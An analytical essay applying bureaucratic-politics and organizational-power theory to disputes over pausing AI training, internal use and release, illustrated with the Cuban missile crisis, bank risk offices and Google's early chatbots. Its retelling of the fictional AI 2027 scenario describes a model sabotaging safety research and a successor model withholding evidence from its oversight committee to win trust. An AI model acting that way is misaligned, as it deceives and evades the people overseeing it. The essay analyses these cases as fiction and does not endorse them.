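# Safety teams against product teams: bureaucratic politics inside AI companies

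## What bureaucratic politics means, and who the factions in an AI company are

Bureaucratic politics is the view that an organization's decisions result from bargaining among its members and units, rather than from a single mind choosing the best option for all of them. Political scientists developed it in the 1960s to explain American foreign policy. It can also be applied to companies, including those that build or sell the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Each of them employs some people to find out what a new model could do wrong, and others to finish and sell it. Several times since 2020, these groups have disagreed about whether to go ahead, and the company has had to delay, halt or carry on with some of its staff opposed.

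Newspapers usually report the result as the company's decision to delay or launch its model. Readers don't learn who objected, what the objectors could do about it, or why they succeeded or failed.

### One blockade, three explanations

The standard statement of the approach comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he explained a single decision three times, each time with different assumptions about what a government is. He turned the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971, and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999, after recordings of the White House meetings became available.

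In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th, spent most of a week in secret talks with a group of advisers known as the ExCom, and announced a naval blockade of the island on the 22nd. Why did he choose a blockade?

The usual answer treats the United States as one person with a problem. Allison calls this the rational policy model. The person weighs the drawbacks and benefits of doing nothing, applying diplomatic pressure, approaching Castro in secret, invading, bombing the sites, and blockading the island. The blockade looks like a good choice by this comparison. It was firmer than talk and less rash than an attack. It left the next move to the Soviet leader Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any fighting would start at sea in the Caribbean, where the American navy was stronger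 than any other.

Under the organizational process model, a government is a loose collection of large organizations, each of which can do only what it has already learned to do. Leaders choose from the options these organizations can offer. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, proposed as many as five hundred sorties against airports and storage depots as well as missile sites. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would be sure to hit them. In the second week of the crisis, civilian analysts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, but by then the blockade was in force. On this account, the option the president had liked best was dropped because of how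 the planners had classed the missiles.

The bureaucratic politics model explains a decision by who wanted what. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, opened the week by arguing that the missiles made little military difference and that the United States should not start a crisis over them. Once he saw that Kennedy would insist on a strong response, he fell back on the blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. On Wednesday the president kept a campaign engagement in Connecticut so that Moscow would notice nothing. By the time he returned, the advisers he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and his counsel Theodore Sorensen, had joined forces behind the blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the CIA wanted a strike, and in Allison's telling their support for it was itself a reason for the president to hesitate.

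Allison wanted the second and third explanations to supplement the first. The three are useful in practice because they direct an analyst to different evidence: the first to the strategic arguments, the second to the planning files, and the third to the list of who attended the meeting.

### How the bargaining works

The actors in Allison's bureaucratic politics model, whom he calls players, are people whose jobs determine much of what they may and must do. A secretary of state, for example, must advise the president and also defend his own department's interests. Each time he gives way to the Pentagon, he strains his officials' loyalty.

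Every player has a stake in the decision, something to gain or lose by it. The stake may be a conviction about what is right for the country, a programme the player has worked on for years, the welfare of friends, or a career. Heads of departments care especially about the health of their organization. Clayton, in *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, quotes a 1972 follow-up by Allison and Morton Halperin, who describe this as the main interest of senior officials. By health they mean that the organization keeps its influence, fulfils its missions and secures the capabilities it needs.

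In this scheme, a player's power depends on three things: bargaining advantages such as formal authority, expertise, status and institutional backing; the skill and will to use them; and what everybody else believes about the first two. A player who fights and loses also loses reputation and is weaker the next time, so sensible players fight only when they have some chance of winning.

Players also cannot choose where to contest a decision. Allison uses the term "action channel" for the regular procedure by which a given type of decision gets made, such as the annual budget round for weapons or the chain of clearances for a diplomatic cable. The channel determines who takes part, when they join, and which department carries out the decision. Channels also have deadlines, which favour confident people. Anyone who hesitates can miss the chance to influence the decision, and people who admit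 doubt lose to those who don't, so players argue for a 51 to 49 judgment as though they were sure of it. This can put anyone whose job is to report that a model *might* be dangerous at a disadvantage.

One group may win outright, but Allison thought the outcome was more often a "resultant", his word for one that bargaining produced and no participant had chosen beforehand. His article gives an example from before the crisis broke. On 4 October 1962 the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a plane over western Cuba, but the plane that found the missiles didn't fly until 14 October. During the ten-day delay, which nobody had proposed, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. They ended up with Air Force pilots in CIA planes.

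The best-known line in the article is an aphorism Allison credits to Don K. Price, "where you stand depends on where you sit." In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, nobody was surprised when an admiral told Congress that the aircraft was a bad gamble with national security and the secretary of the Air Force praised what it could do with an atomic bomb. The aphorism applies between ranks as well as between departments. A leader wants to keep his options open until the uncertainty clears, while the officials below him want to get his attention and then make him confident enough to act.

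### The objections

The most damaging criticism is that presidents do not need to bargain. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, pointed out that the president chooses most of the important players, appoints people who share his values, and sets the rules. He can make the departments bring him alternatives on any issue he attends to. Even on other issues, his subordinates try to guess what he would want, so they quarrel within limits he has set.

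Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, raise the same objection, asking why a leader would bargain with people he can dismiss. They give two possible reasons. A subordinate may have allies outside the hierarchy, in Congress for example, who can make the leader's life difficult. Or the subordinate may know things the leader does not, and so control which problems reach the leader, what advice he hears and how his orders are carried out. They also cite a 1975 empirical comparison by Wilfrid Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely where the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. That distinction seems to me too sharp to hold in every case, but it lets an analyst check how closely leaders were paying attention and whether they had a clear preference, instead of accepting or rejecting the objection outright.

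Bendor and Hammond think that Allison's evidence on the blockade counts against him. They see little logrolling or splitting of differences in the ExCom, and a president who took the course that he and his closest associates favoured. Kennedy did begin the week wanting the air strike, as Allison's defenders can point out, but trusted advisers could have changed his mind by argument alone. Bendor and Hammond distinguish people who want different things from people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Bargaining happens when goals differ, whereas people who share a goal try to convince each other first, though the argument can still get very heated. For example, two executives who both dread a catastrophe may quarrel bitterly over what a test result means.

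They also complain that Allison's scheme is too loose to yield firm predictions. It takes in position, personality, old obligations, operating style, misunderstandings and luck, and they call it an "analytical kitchen sink". It can use the aphorism about seats to explain a player who backs his department, and personal "baggage" to explain one who doesn't, as when McNamara took a milder line than many of his generals. They add that Allison wrote about politics in a hierarchy but said almost nothing about what the hierarchy does. They suggest keeping only a few variables, such as authority, expertise and outside political support, and paying attention to who reports to whom. If an analyst writes down the stakes and the procedure before looking at the outcome, the explanation can at least be tested.

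Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the approach on American decisions about the composition of naval forces, where one would expect aviators, submariners and surface officers each to push for their own kind of vessel. An officer's branch predicted little, even though Allison had claimed that a player's seat predicts his stance with high reliability on budgets and procurement. A defender can reply that an outcome depends on power as well as stance, so a failed prediction does not show which of the two was misjudged. This reply preserves the general idea, but it does not justify inferring people's opinions from an organization chart.

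The approach is still in use despite these criticisms. Writing after the book's 1999 edition, the political scientist Hoyt still described the approach as the most visible and elaborated framework for how governments make foreign policy. The critics leave intact its list of things to find out: what each player stood to lose, what each could hold back, which procedure applied, and whether the person at the top was paying attention.

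### The players in an AI company

The chief executive of an AI company resembles Krasner's president. He appoints most of the people who run its subunits (teams or departments with their own task, budget and head) and can usually dismiss them. He also depends on outsiders he did not appoint, and on specialists who know more about the models than he does. The rewards in the table follow from the nature of each job, and individuals will differ.

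| Player | Earns credit for | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Finding risks; safeguards that work | Expertise, their endorsement, safeguards that a launch needs |
| Evaluators, who test models before use or release | Thorough tests, delivered on time | A finished report or a favourable finding |
| Product and sales | Users, revenue, launches on schedule | Engineering time for changes; knowledge of customers |
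| Capability researchers, who make models more able | Better models, sooner than rivals | Scarce skills, and so the next model |
| Security | No thefts and no break-ins | Access to systems and networks |
| Legal | Few lawsuits and fines | Clearance of contracts, claims and launches |
| Chief executive | Growth, funding, a place at the front | Approval, budgets, promotion |
| Board | Keeping the company to its purpose and solvent | Confidence in the chief executive, whom it can remove |
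| Investors and cloud partners | Returns; customers for their data centres | The next round of money; computing power |
| Staff as a body | Pay, shares, work they can defend | Their labour |

Some of these powers are formal. A unit has a veto if the procedure requires its consent, and a superior who goes ahead without that consent overrides the veto. The staff's power is informal and comes mostly from the exit threat, a credible threat to leave unless a decision changes. Capability researchers can make this threat individually because a rival would quickly hire them, while most other employees have to make it together.

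Formal approval still rests with a few people. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, the consequential go or no-go decisions are made by senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of a company's scaling policy, and safety and security committees. Everyone else in the table has to persuade that small group.

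Evaluators and safety researchers have influence mainly because they know what the model did in tests. Such information is the second of Bendor and Hammond's two reasons for a leader to bargain. That advantage may be shrinking, as people read less and less of what the models do. According to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and human staff review about 50 of them.

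A safety team's position in the company matters as much as what it knows. In *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, Drezner studied government agencies built around an idea, which he calls missionary institutions. He argued that insulating them from other agencies makes them more likely to survive but unlikely to influence broad policy. Similarly, a safety group with its own budget and research agenda could last for years without affecting a single launch. A group inside the release process has a say in every launch, but may have to get its staff and computing power from the people it delays.

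Reporting lines have a similar effect. Bendor and Hammond cite Warner Schilling's 1962 argument about plans to reorganize the American armed forces. He wrote that new commands would change which quarrels between the services stayed inside a command and which went to the top, but would not end them. If evaluators report to the head of research, that person can settle a dispute about a bad test result. If they report to the chief executive or a board committee, the dispute goes there instead.

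### Three things a company can pause

A pause is any deliberate delay or halt in training, use inside the company, or release. These are separate decisions, so a company can stop one while the others continue. Pistillo and colleagues list approving a costly training run and deploying a model, internally or externally, among the choices that need authorization.

A pause in *training* means the company stops, or does not start, the computation that produces a new model or improves an existing one. This affects capability researchers first, since expensive chips stand idle or go to other work and the next model is delayed. Customers notice nothing for months, so the product side may not resist much unless it has already promised a release date.

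A pause in *internal use* keeps a finished or half-finished model away from the company's own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an earlier Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. The pause takes a tool away from researchers and engineers without withdrawing anything already on sale to customers.

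A pause in *release* keeps the model from the public or from paying customers. This hurts the product and sales teams, and investors who expected the revenue. Researchers may hardly mind, since they can keep using the model. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may eventually choose to cut back external deployment to keep a competitive lead. An outsider therefore can't infer much from a delayed release about whether the company has slowed down.

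The default outcome when nobody decides can also differ. A training run continues until somebody stops it. A model that needs approval isn't released until somebody gives it, though once a launch date is announced, the model may in practice ship unless somebody stops it.

### Why researchers have a stake in speed

Internal use of AI models has weakened the distinction between sellers in a hurry and researchers who can wait, which was easier to draw when models were mainly products. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that built them, because they could take over the scarcest and most valuable labour there, that of AI researchers. The company furthest ahead could then use its lead to get further ahead.

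By late 2026 much of this had happened, according to the companies' own figures. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Companies publish these numbers voluntarily and each uses its own measure, so the numbers can't be used to compare firms. They do indicate what researchers would lose if a company paused internal use of a new model, although they could usually fall back on an older model and would lose only the difference between the two.

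There is also an arithmetical reason why the pressure grows. Pistillo and colleagues borrow it from computer engineering, where it goes by the name of Amdahl's law. Suppose agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people did. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents do 90 percent of the work at ten times the speed, the company moves about 5.3 times as fast, and the tenth still done by people takes up more than half of the time. If agents take over half of that remaining work too, the factor rises to about 6.9. As other steps speed up, the steps people still perform become more conspicuous, and these include safety reviews and approvals. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Capability researchers in this position have reasons to resent a slow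 review that are unrelated to sales, so they count as part of the product side whenever they gain from speed.

### Where the two camps break down

The safety side is the teams responsible for finding, measuring or reducing a model's risks, and the product side is the teams responsible for shipping, selling or speeding up models. Each side picks up allies on particular questions. The labels are useful for describing a given dispute but not the workforce as a whole.

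Many people do both kinds of work. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. An engineer who builds a monitoring system may make a launch possible. Safety teams also use the newest models. Pistillo and colleagues describe agents that generate test data and environments and that summarize and filter evaluation findings. Halting internal use can delay safety research too, so a safety researcher may oppose it.

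Safety staff also disagree with one another, often while sharing the same aim. One thinks a dangerous test result calls for a halt. Another thinks the test was unrealistic. A third accepts the result but still wants to continue, believing that a careful company has to stay at the front to have any influence over the careless ones. An outsider couldn't tell from their job titles who holds which view. On the product side, a sales manager with nervous corporate customers may want a delay more than some safety researchers do, and a lawyer's position can change with the latest lawsuit.

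## What bargaining theory predicts when a pause is contested

Knowing who wants a delay isn't enough to predict who will get one. Sociologists and management scholars have studied why some departments get their way more often than others, and economists have studied how outcomes depend on who is allowed to make a proposal and what happens if it fails. Their research covered breweries, universities, banks and school budgets, but the results are specific enough to use for predictions about a contested pause.

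### Why some departments are stronger than others

The heads of a company's departments often have the same formal rank. *Power within organizations* (2012) discusses a paper on industrial firms in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they were unlikely to have the same power. Perrow had asked managers at twelve firms which department was the most powerful, and at eleven the answer was sales.

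The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied his country's state tobacco factories, where rules settled nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them far more influence than their place in the hierarchy suggested. Crozier concluded that power goes to whoever controls an area of uncertainty.

Hickson, who came across Crozier's idea in a textbook footnote, tells in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) how he and four colleagues at the University of Alberta built a theory on it. In the resulting paper, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) trace the power of a subunit to the division of labour rather than to the personality or rank of its head. Three conditions make a unit strong:

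- It copes with an uncertainty that matters to the other units. Facing the uncertainty is not enough. A sales department in an erratic market becomes powerful if it keeps the orders steady anyway.
- It is hard to replace, whether by another unit or by an outside supplier.
- It is central, meaning that many other units depend on its work and that the organization's output suffers quickly if it stops.

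In an AI company, a safety team that reports a possible danger adds to everyone's uncertainty. On this theory, it gains influence if it can also resolve that uncertainty, by ruling out the danger or by building the safeguard that lets the model ship. The theory also predicts less influence for long-term research, because it is less central to the company's operations. A group studying how to control future models could stop work for a month without delaying a launch, but customers would notice within minutes if the engineers who run the servers stopped. Evaluators are more central than long-term researchers, but an outside testing firm can do part of their job.

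*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) reported the test, which covered 28 departments in seven small breweries and packaging factories. Hickson explains that the team picked these firms because each had the same easily understood departments, so a marketing department could be compared with other marketing departments. Coping with uncertainty was the condition most closely tied to power. But 28 departments is a small sample, and brewing is a far more settled business than training AI models. The study also took only one round of measurements, so it could not show whether coping had made a department powerful or whether powerful departments had taken over the important problems.

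Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, later questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. The sociologist Stewart Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, objected that it was still open to an older complaint about theories of this type, that they neglect how people actually exercise power. This matters for AI companies, where staff may disagree about which uncertainty is critical. If the chief executive thinks the main unknown is whether a rival will launch first, a team that is excellent at measuring bioweapons risk does not reduce the uncertainty the chief executive cares about most.

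### Who brings in the money

The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organizations depend on resources from others to survive. In their account, the unit within an organization that secures the scarcest essential resources gains power over the rest.

In *Organizational Decision-Making as a Political Process*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) tested the idea on 29 departments of the University of Illinois. They measured each department's power by interviewing department heads and by counting the department's members on the major university committees. The more powerful a department was, the less its budget and teaching staff depended on its workload and on how many students wanted its courses. The two measures agreed well enough that Pfeffer and Salancik thought researchers could skip the interviews. By the same reasoning,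 an outsider could learn something about power in an AI company from who sits on its launch committee.

A companion paper, *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making* (Salancik and Pfeffer, 1974), found that the best predictor of a department's power was the outside grants and contracts it brought in. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) examined another set of budget decisions and found that coalitions were easiest to detect when resources were relatively scarce.

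In an AI company, the equivalents of research grants are revenue, investment and computing power. Product teams bring in revenue directly and help to attract investment and computing power, while safety teams mostly use these resources. Safety teams can gain some standing by winning over a regulator or a nervous corporate customer, but only when the company needs that party's approval.

Such advantages tend to last, because a strong unit can use its power to get more of the resources that made it strong. A 1996 working paper, *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*, quotes Salancik and Pfeffer's claim that subunits use power "to enhance their own survival". In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, Salancik and Pfeffer nevertheless treat this kind of politics as healthy. They argue that it is one of the few ways to keep an organization in line with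 its circumstances, which formal authority, regulations and central control tend to obscure. A safety researcher could disagree, since a rule that ties a launch to a test result is useful because it still applies when every customer and investor is pressing for the launch.

### Risk officers in American banks

The closest equivalent to a safety team in an older industry is probably a bank's risk office, which brings in no revenue, sometimes has to stop profitable business, and exists to prevent losses that in most years do not happen.

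Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built an index of how strong and independent the risk office was, with six ingredients:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
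- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

Their main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 percent.

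Banks that scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli had seriously considered that they might find no relationship, because banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks. Only 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. The officer's standing still varied. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 percent of the banks.

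The study does not prove that strong risk officers restrained their banks. Before any adjustment for differences such as size, the evidence was mixed. Banks in the upper half of the index had significantly lower tail risk than the rest, but the plain correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was not statistically significant. The link was clearer after the adjustments, but they cannot establish what caused it. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Some evidence supports this explanation, since banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk offices over the following decade, so their appetite for risk may have changed little. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the link. The same doubt applies to an AI company whose safety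 team usually wins, since its chief executive may simply be cautious.

### One launch under four procedures

A unit's strength only partly determines the outcome, because the same people with the same preferences can reach different outcomes under different rules. The following example uses invented numbers.

The method comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official proposes a public budget, such as a school district's, to voters who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed in advance. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept. To solve such a problem, one works out how the decider would fare by refusing, lists the offers that would be no worse for the decider, and picks the one the proposer likes best.

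Suppose a company has a finished model. The product team wants a delay of 0 weeks, the safety team wants 12, and the chief executive wants 3. Each one's loss is the distance between the actual delay *x* and the delay they want, so the chief executive's loss is |*x* − 3|. Everyone knows these numbers, nobody can amend an offer, and anyone indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer accepts it.

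**(a) The default is to launch now, safety proposes a delay, and the chief executive decides.** If he refuses, the model launches at once and he loses |0 − 3| = 3. He will therefore accept any delay with |*x* − 3| ≤ 3, or 0 to 6 weeks. Safety wants the longest delay he will accept, so it proposes 6 weeks and he agrees.

**(b) The default is a 12-week hold, the product team proposes, and the chief executive decides.** If he refuses, the delay is 12 weeks, which is |12 − 3| = 9 weeks from the 3 he prefers, so he will accept any delay from 0 to 12 weeks. The product team proposes 0, which is only 3 weeks from his preference, and the model launches at once.

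**(c) The default is a 12-week hold and the safety team has a veto.** Twelve weeks is the safety team's ideal, so the team refuses any other offer and the delay is 12 weeks.

**(d) As in (c), but the chief executive can override the veto at a loss to himself equivalent to 5 weeks.** If he overrides, he chooses his ideal delay of 3 weeks, so his total loss is 0 + 5 = 5. He will therefore accept any delay *x* for which |*x* − 3| ≤ 5, which means at most 8 weeks. The safety team settles for 8 weeks because if it insisted on 12, he would override the veto and it would get only 3.

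In case (a) the safety team gets twice the delay the chief executive wanted, because he also dislikes an immediate launch. If the default were a 2-week delay, he would refuse anything over 4 weeks, and if it were 3 weeks, he would refuse any change. A proposer therefore gains most when the default is bad for the person who decides.

Cases (a) and (b) change both the default and the proposer. Separating the two, with the chief executive deciding each time, gives these delays:

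| | Safety proposes | Product proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Default is launch now | 6 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Default is a 12-week hold | 12 weeks | 0 weeks |

A favourable default gives the safety team 6 more weeks if that team also writes the proposal, but no extra weeks if the product team writes it. If the safety team has a veto as well as the default, as in (c), it keeps all 12 weeks whoever writes the proposal.

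The result in (d) depends on the safety team making the last offer. If the chief executive makes it instead, he can offer 3 weeks. The safety team knows that he would rather override (a loss of 5) than wait 12 weeks (a loss of 9), so it would gain nothing by refusing, and it accepts. He then gets everything he wanted without the loss from an override. If he would lose 9 weeks or more by overriding, he would have no reason to do it, and the safety team would get its full 12.

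The results also depend on the ban on amendments. A chief executive who can write his own proposal gets 3 weeks in both (a) and (b), which illustrates Krasner's objection about presidents. He loses this advantage if he is too busy to draft a proposal, or if he doesn't know that a 3-week option exists, for instance because the evaluators have told him that the tests take 6 weeks. The example follows Romer and Rosenthal's method in treating everyone's ideal as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a convincing test result could persuade the product team that it wants a delay too.

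### Six predictions

The predictions below combine the departmental theories, the delay example and Allison's account of bargaining. Each includes a description of what would count against it.

| Name | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The side that inaction favours wins | The other side obtains a decision and gets its way |
| Dependence | The unit that others cannot do without wins | A unit the company could easily replace beats one it could not |
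| Consent | Safety wins where its consent is needed and an override is costly | Safety refuses, an override would be costly, and the company goes ahead |
| Exit | A mass threat to leave beats formal authority, while a few departures weaken the side that leaves | Leaders sit out a credible mass threat, or a few resignations win the departing side's case |
| Shock | Incidents and rivals' moves shift power more than arguments do | An internal argument reverses a decision when nothing has changed outside |
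| Compromise | The usual outcome is a short or partial delay | Most disputes end in a launch on schedule or in everything the safety side asked for |

The *Default* prediction looks doubtful after the delay example, in which product got an immediate launch against a 12-week hold. But in that example the chief executive always decided, without delay or any other burden. The prediction should be most accurate where a decision is hard to get because a committee seldom meets, the leader is travelling, or nobody is sure who has the authority. An analyst must also identify the default at the start of the dispute, which an announced launch date may already have changed.

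*Dependence* is the prediction most open to abuse, because an analyst can always claim afterward that the company couldn't have managed without the winner. Hickson's three conditions offer some protection, since the analyst can ask before the outcome is known how long the company could run without the unit and who else could do its work. Capability researchers may be indispensable to the next model and a small safeguards team to this month's launch, in which case the prediction depends on which of these the dispute is about.

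*Consent* follows from cases (c) and (d). A written right to refuse has little effect unless overriding it has bad consequences for the person who does so. These may include public embarrassment, a broken contract with a partner, questions from a regulator, or a resignation that newspapers would notice. An executive who expects praise for shipping on time may not mind much if the override discredits the company's written policy.

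The term *exit* comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its most determined critics just when it needs them. If five members of a safety team resign in protest, the remaining team may therefore object less.

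Case (d) gives a rough idea of how much the number of employees threatening to leave matters. If hundreds threaten to leave over an override, the harm to the chief executive from overriding might rise from the equivalent of 5 weeks to 9 or more, and the safety team can hold out for the full 12. If a handful of people have already left, they can no longer threaten to leave. The harm from an override might then fall to 2 weeks and the settlement to 5. Hirschman did not think staying was always better, though. He noted that officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the Johnson administration, where colleagues came to see them as house dissenters and discounted their objections in advance. Outsiders also learn things from some resignations that they would not have learned otherwise.

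The *Shock* prediction concerns changes in what the chief executive wants. In case (a), suppose a rival's launch moves his ideal delay from 3 weeks to 1. The longest delay he will accept, and so safety's best offer, falls from 6 weeks to 2. If an embarrassing incident instead moves his ideal from 3 weeks to 6, he will accept up to 12, and safety gets everything it wanted. An argument could also move his ideal, but he already knows the stake of whoever makes it and can discount it accordingly, whereas everyone can see a break-in or a competitor's product. Incidents and rival launches are likely to push in opposite directions, so the prediction is of little use for a week in which both happen.

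*Compromise* restates Allison's idea of a resultant, and it needs a strict definition because nearly any decision gives both sides something. An outcome counts only if some step is delayed, and the delay is shorter than the safety side asked for or covers less of training, internal use and release, so a launch on schedule with an extra page of warnings does not qualify.

The predictions can conflict in a single dispute. For example, a training run continues by default even if the safety team has a right to stop it, and capability researchers who want to go faster can threaten to leave en masse. Such disputes are more informative because one of the two predictions has to fail.

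### The vote in AI 2027

A vote on a contested pause is the turning point of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story about an invented American company called OpenBrain. Because the story is fiction, the vote is evidence only of what the group assumed about such votes, though Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

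In the story's September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and has significant control over the company's daily operations. Safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work. They want to shelve it and go back to its predecessor, Agent-3, until they understand what is going on. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Then someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the American government amends an existing contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee.

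The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Executives and less worried researchers reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive, who "feigns neutrality", suggests extra safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

The story then splits into two endings based on the committee's vote on Agent-4. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to continue internal use, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two people changing sides would reverse the result. The members are company leaders and "several government employees". *AI 2027* doesn't list them or give the number from each side, so readers can't tell whether the company outvoted the government or the members split along other lines. A different, larger committee appears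 later in the slowdown ending, after OpenBrain has absorbed its American rivals' projects. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

*Default* and *Dependence* both point towards the race ending. Agent-4 is already at work, so it stays in use unless the committee acts. It also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and the company has only about ten researchers with experience of aligning systems this advanced. *Consent* does not help the safety team, which can brief the committee but has no power to refuse. The team has "no recourse" after it loses the vote in the race ending.

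*Shock* explains why the committee exists better than it explains the committee's decision. The safety team's internal memo led to tense meetings but no pause, while the leak of the same memo brought in the government within about a month. The slowdown ending attributes the vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the same leak, the same pressure and the news that DeepCent is close behind also precede the opposite vote in the race ending. Someone who accepted *Shock* and knew every event up to the vote still could not predict the result.

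The story touches on *Exit* when the White House considers replacing the chief executive and backs off after intense protests by employees. This fits the idea that a workforce can defeat formal authority, although protesting is not quite the same as threatening to leave. The worried researchers never threaten to resign together, and the story does not explore whether such a threat might have changed two votes.

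*Compromise* has different results in the two endings. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that delay nothing, so on the strict reading the safety side has lost. After the vote to slow down, the company locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating, but doesn't immediately shut the model off. The copies now have to send each other messages in English that weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them contradicting one another, and obtain the evidence for a shutdown that the safety team lacked before the vote. Here a partial measure gives the safety side the means to win the rest of what it had asked for.

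In the race ending, the committee loses control of its own information to the next model, Agent-5, which withholds evidence that would make the members stop and shows them only evidence that would make them trust it more. Bendor and Hammond listed a subordinate's control of information as one reason a leader might have to bargain, but they were thinking of human subordinates, whom a leader could at least play off against one another.

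Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point, and said they thought slowing down was the better choice. In a note to that ending, *AI 2027* reports, based on private conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies did not think they would need to slow down at all.

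## Google, 2020 to 2023: reviewers hold back a chatbot, then lose to a launch date

Google researchers had a working chatbot by 2020, but the company did not launch Bard, its public answer to ChatGPT, until March 2023. For most of that time, Google's leaders refused to release a chatbot, citing safety and fairness, even though some engineers wanted a launch. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the same leaders wanted to launch one, and they overruled the reviewers who objected.

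### The chatbot that stayed inside

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. The fullest account of its early years is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article. When the researchers published a paper on Meena in 2020, they also wanted to give outsiders at least limited access to it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an earlier language model. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the company's chatbots until 2020, said they refused because Meena fell short of Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to supply image recognition for Pentagon drones.

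Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Later they also asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team did experiment with LaMDA. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played recordings of two conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane, but the audience could not try the chatbot.

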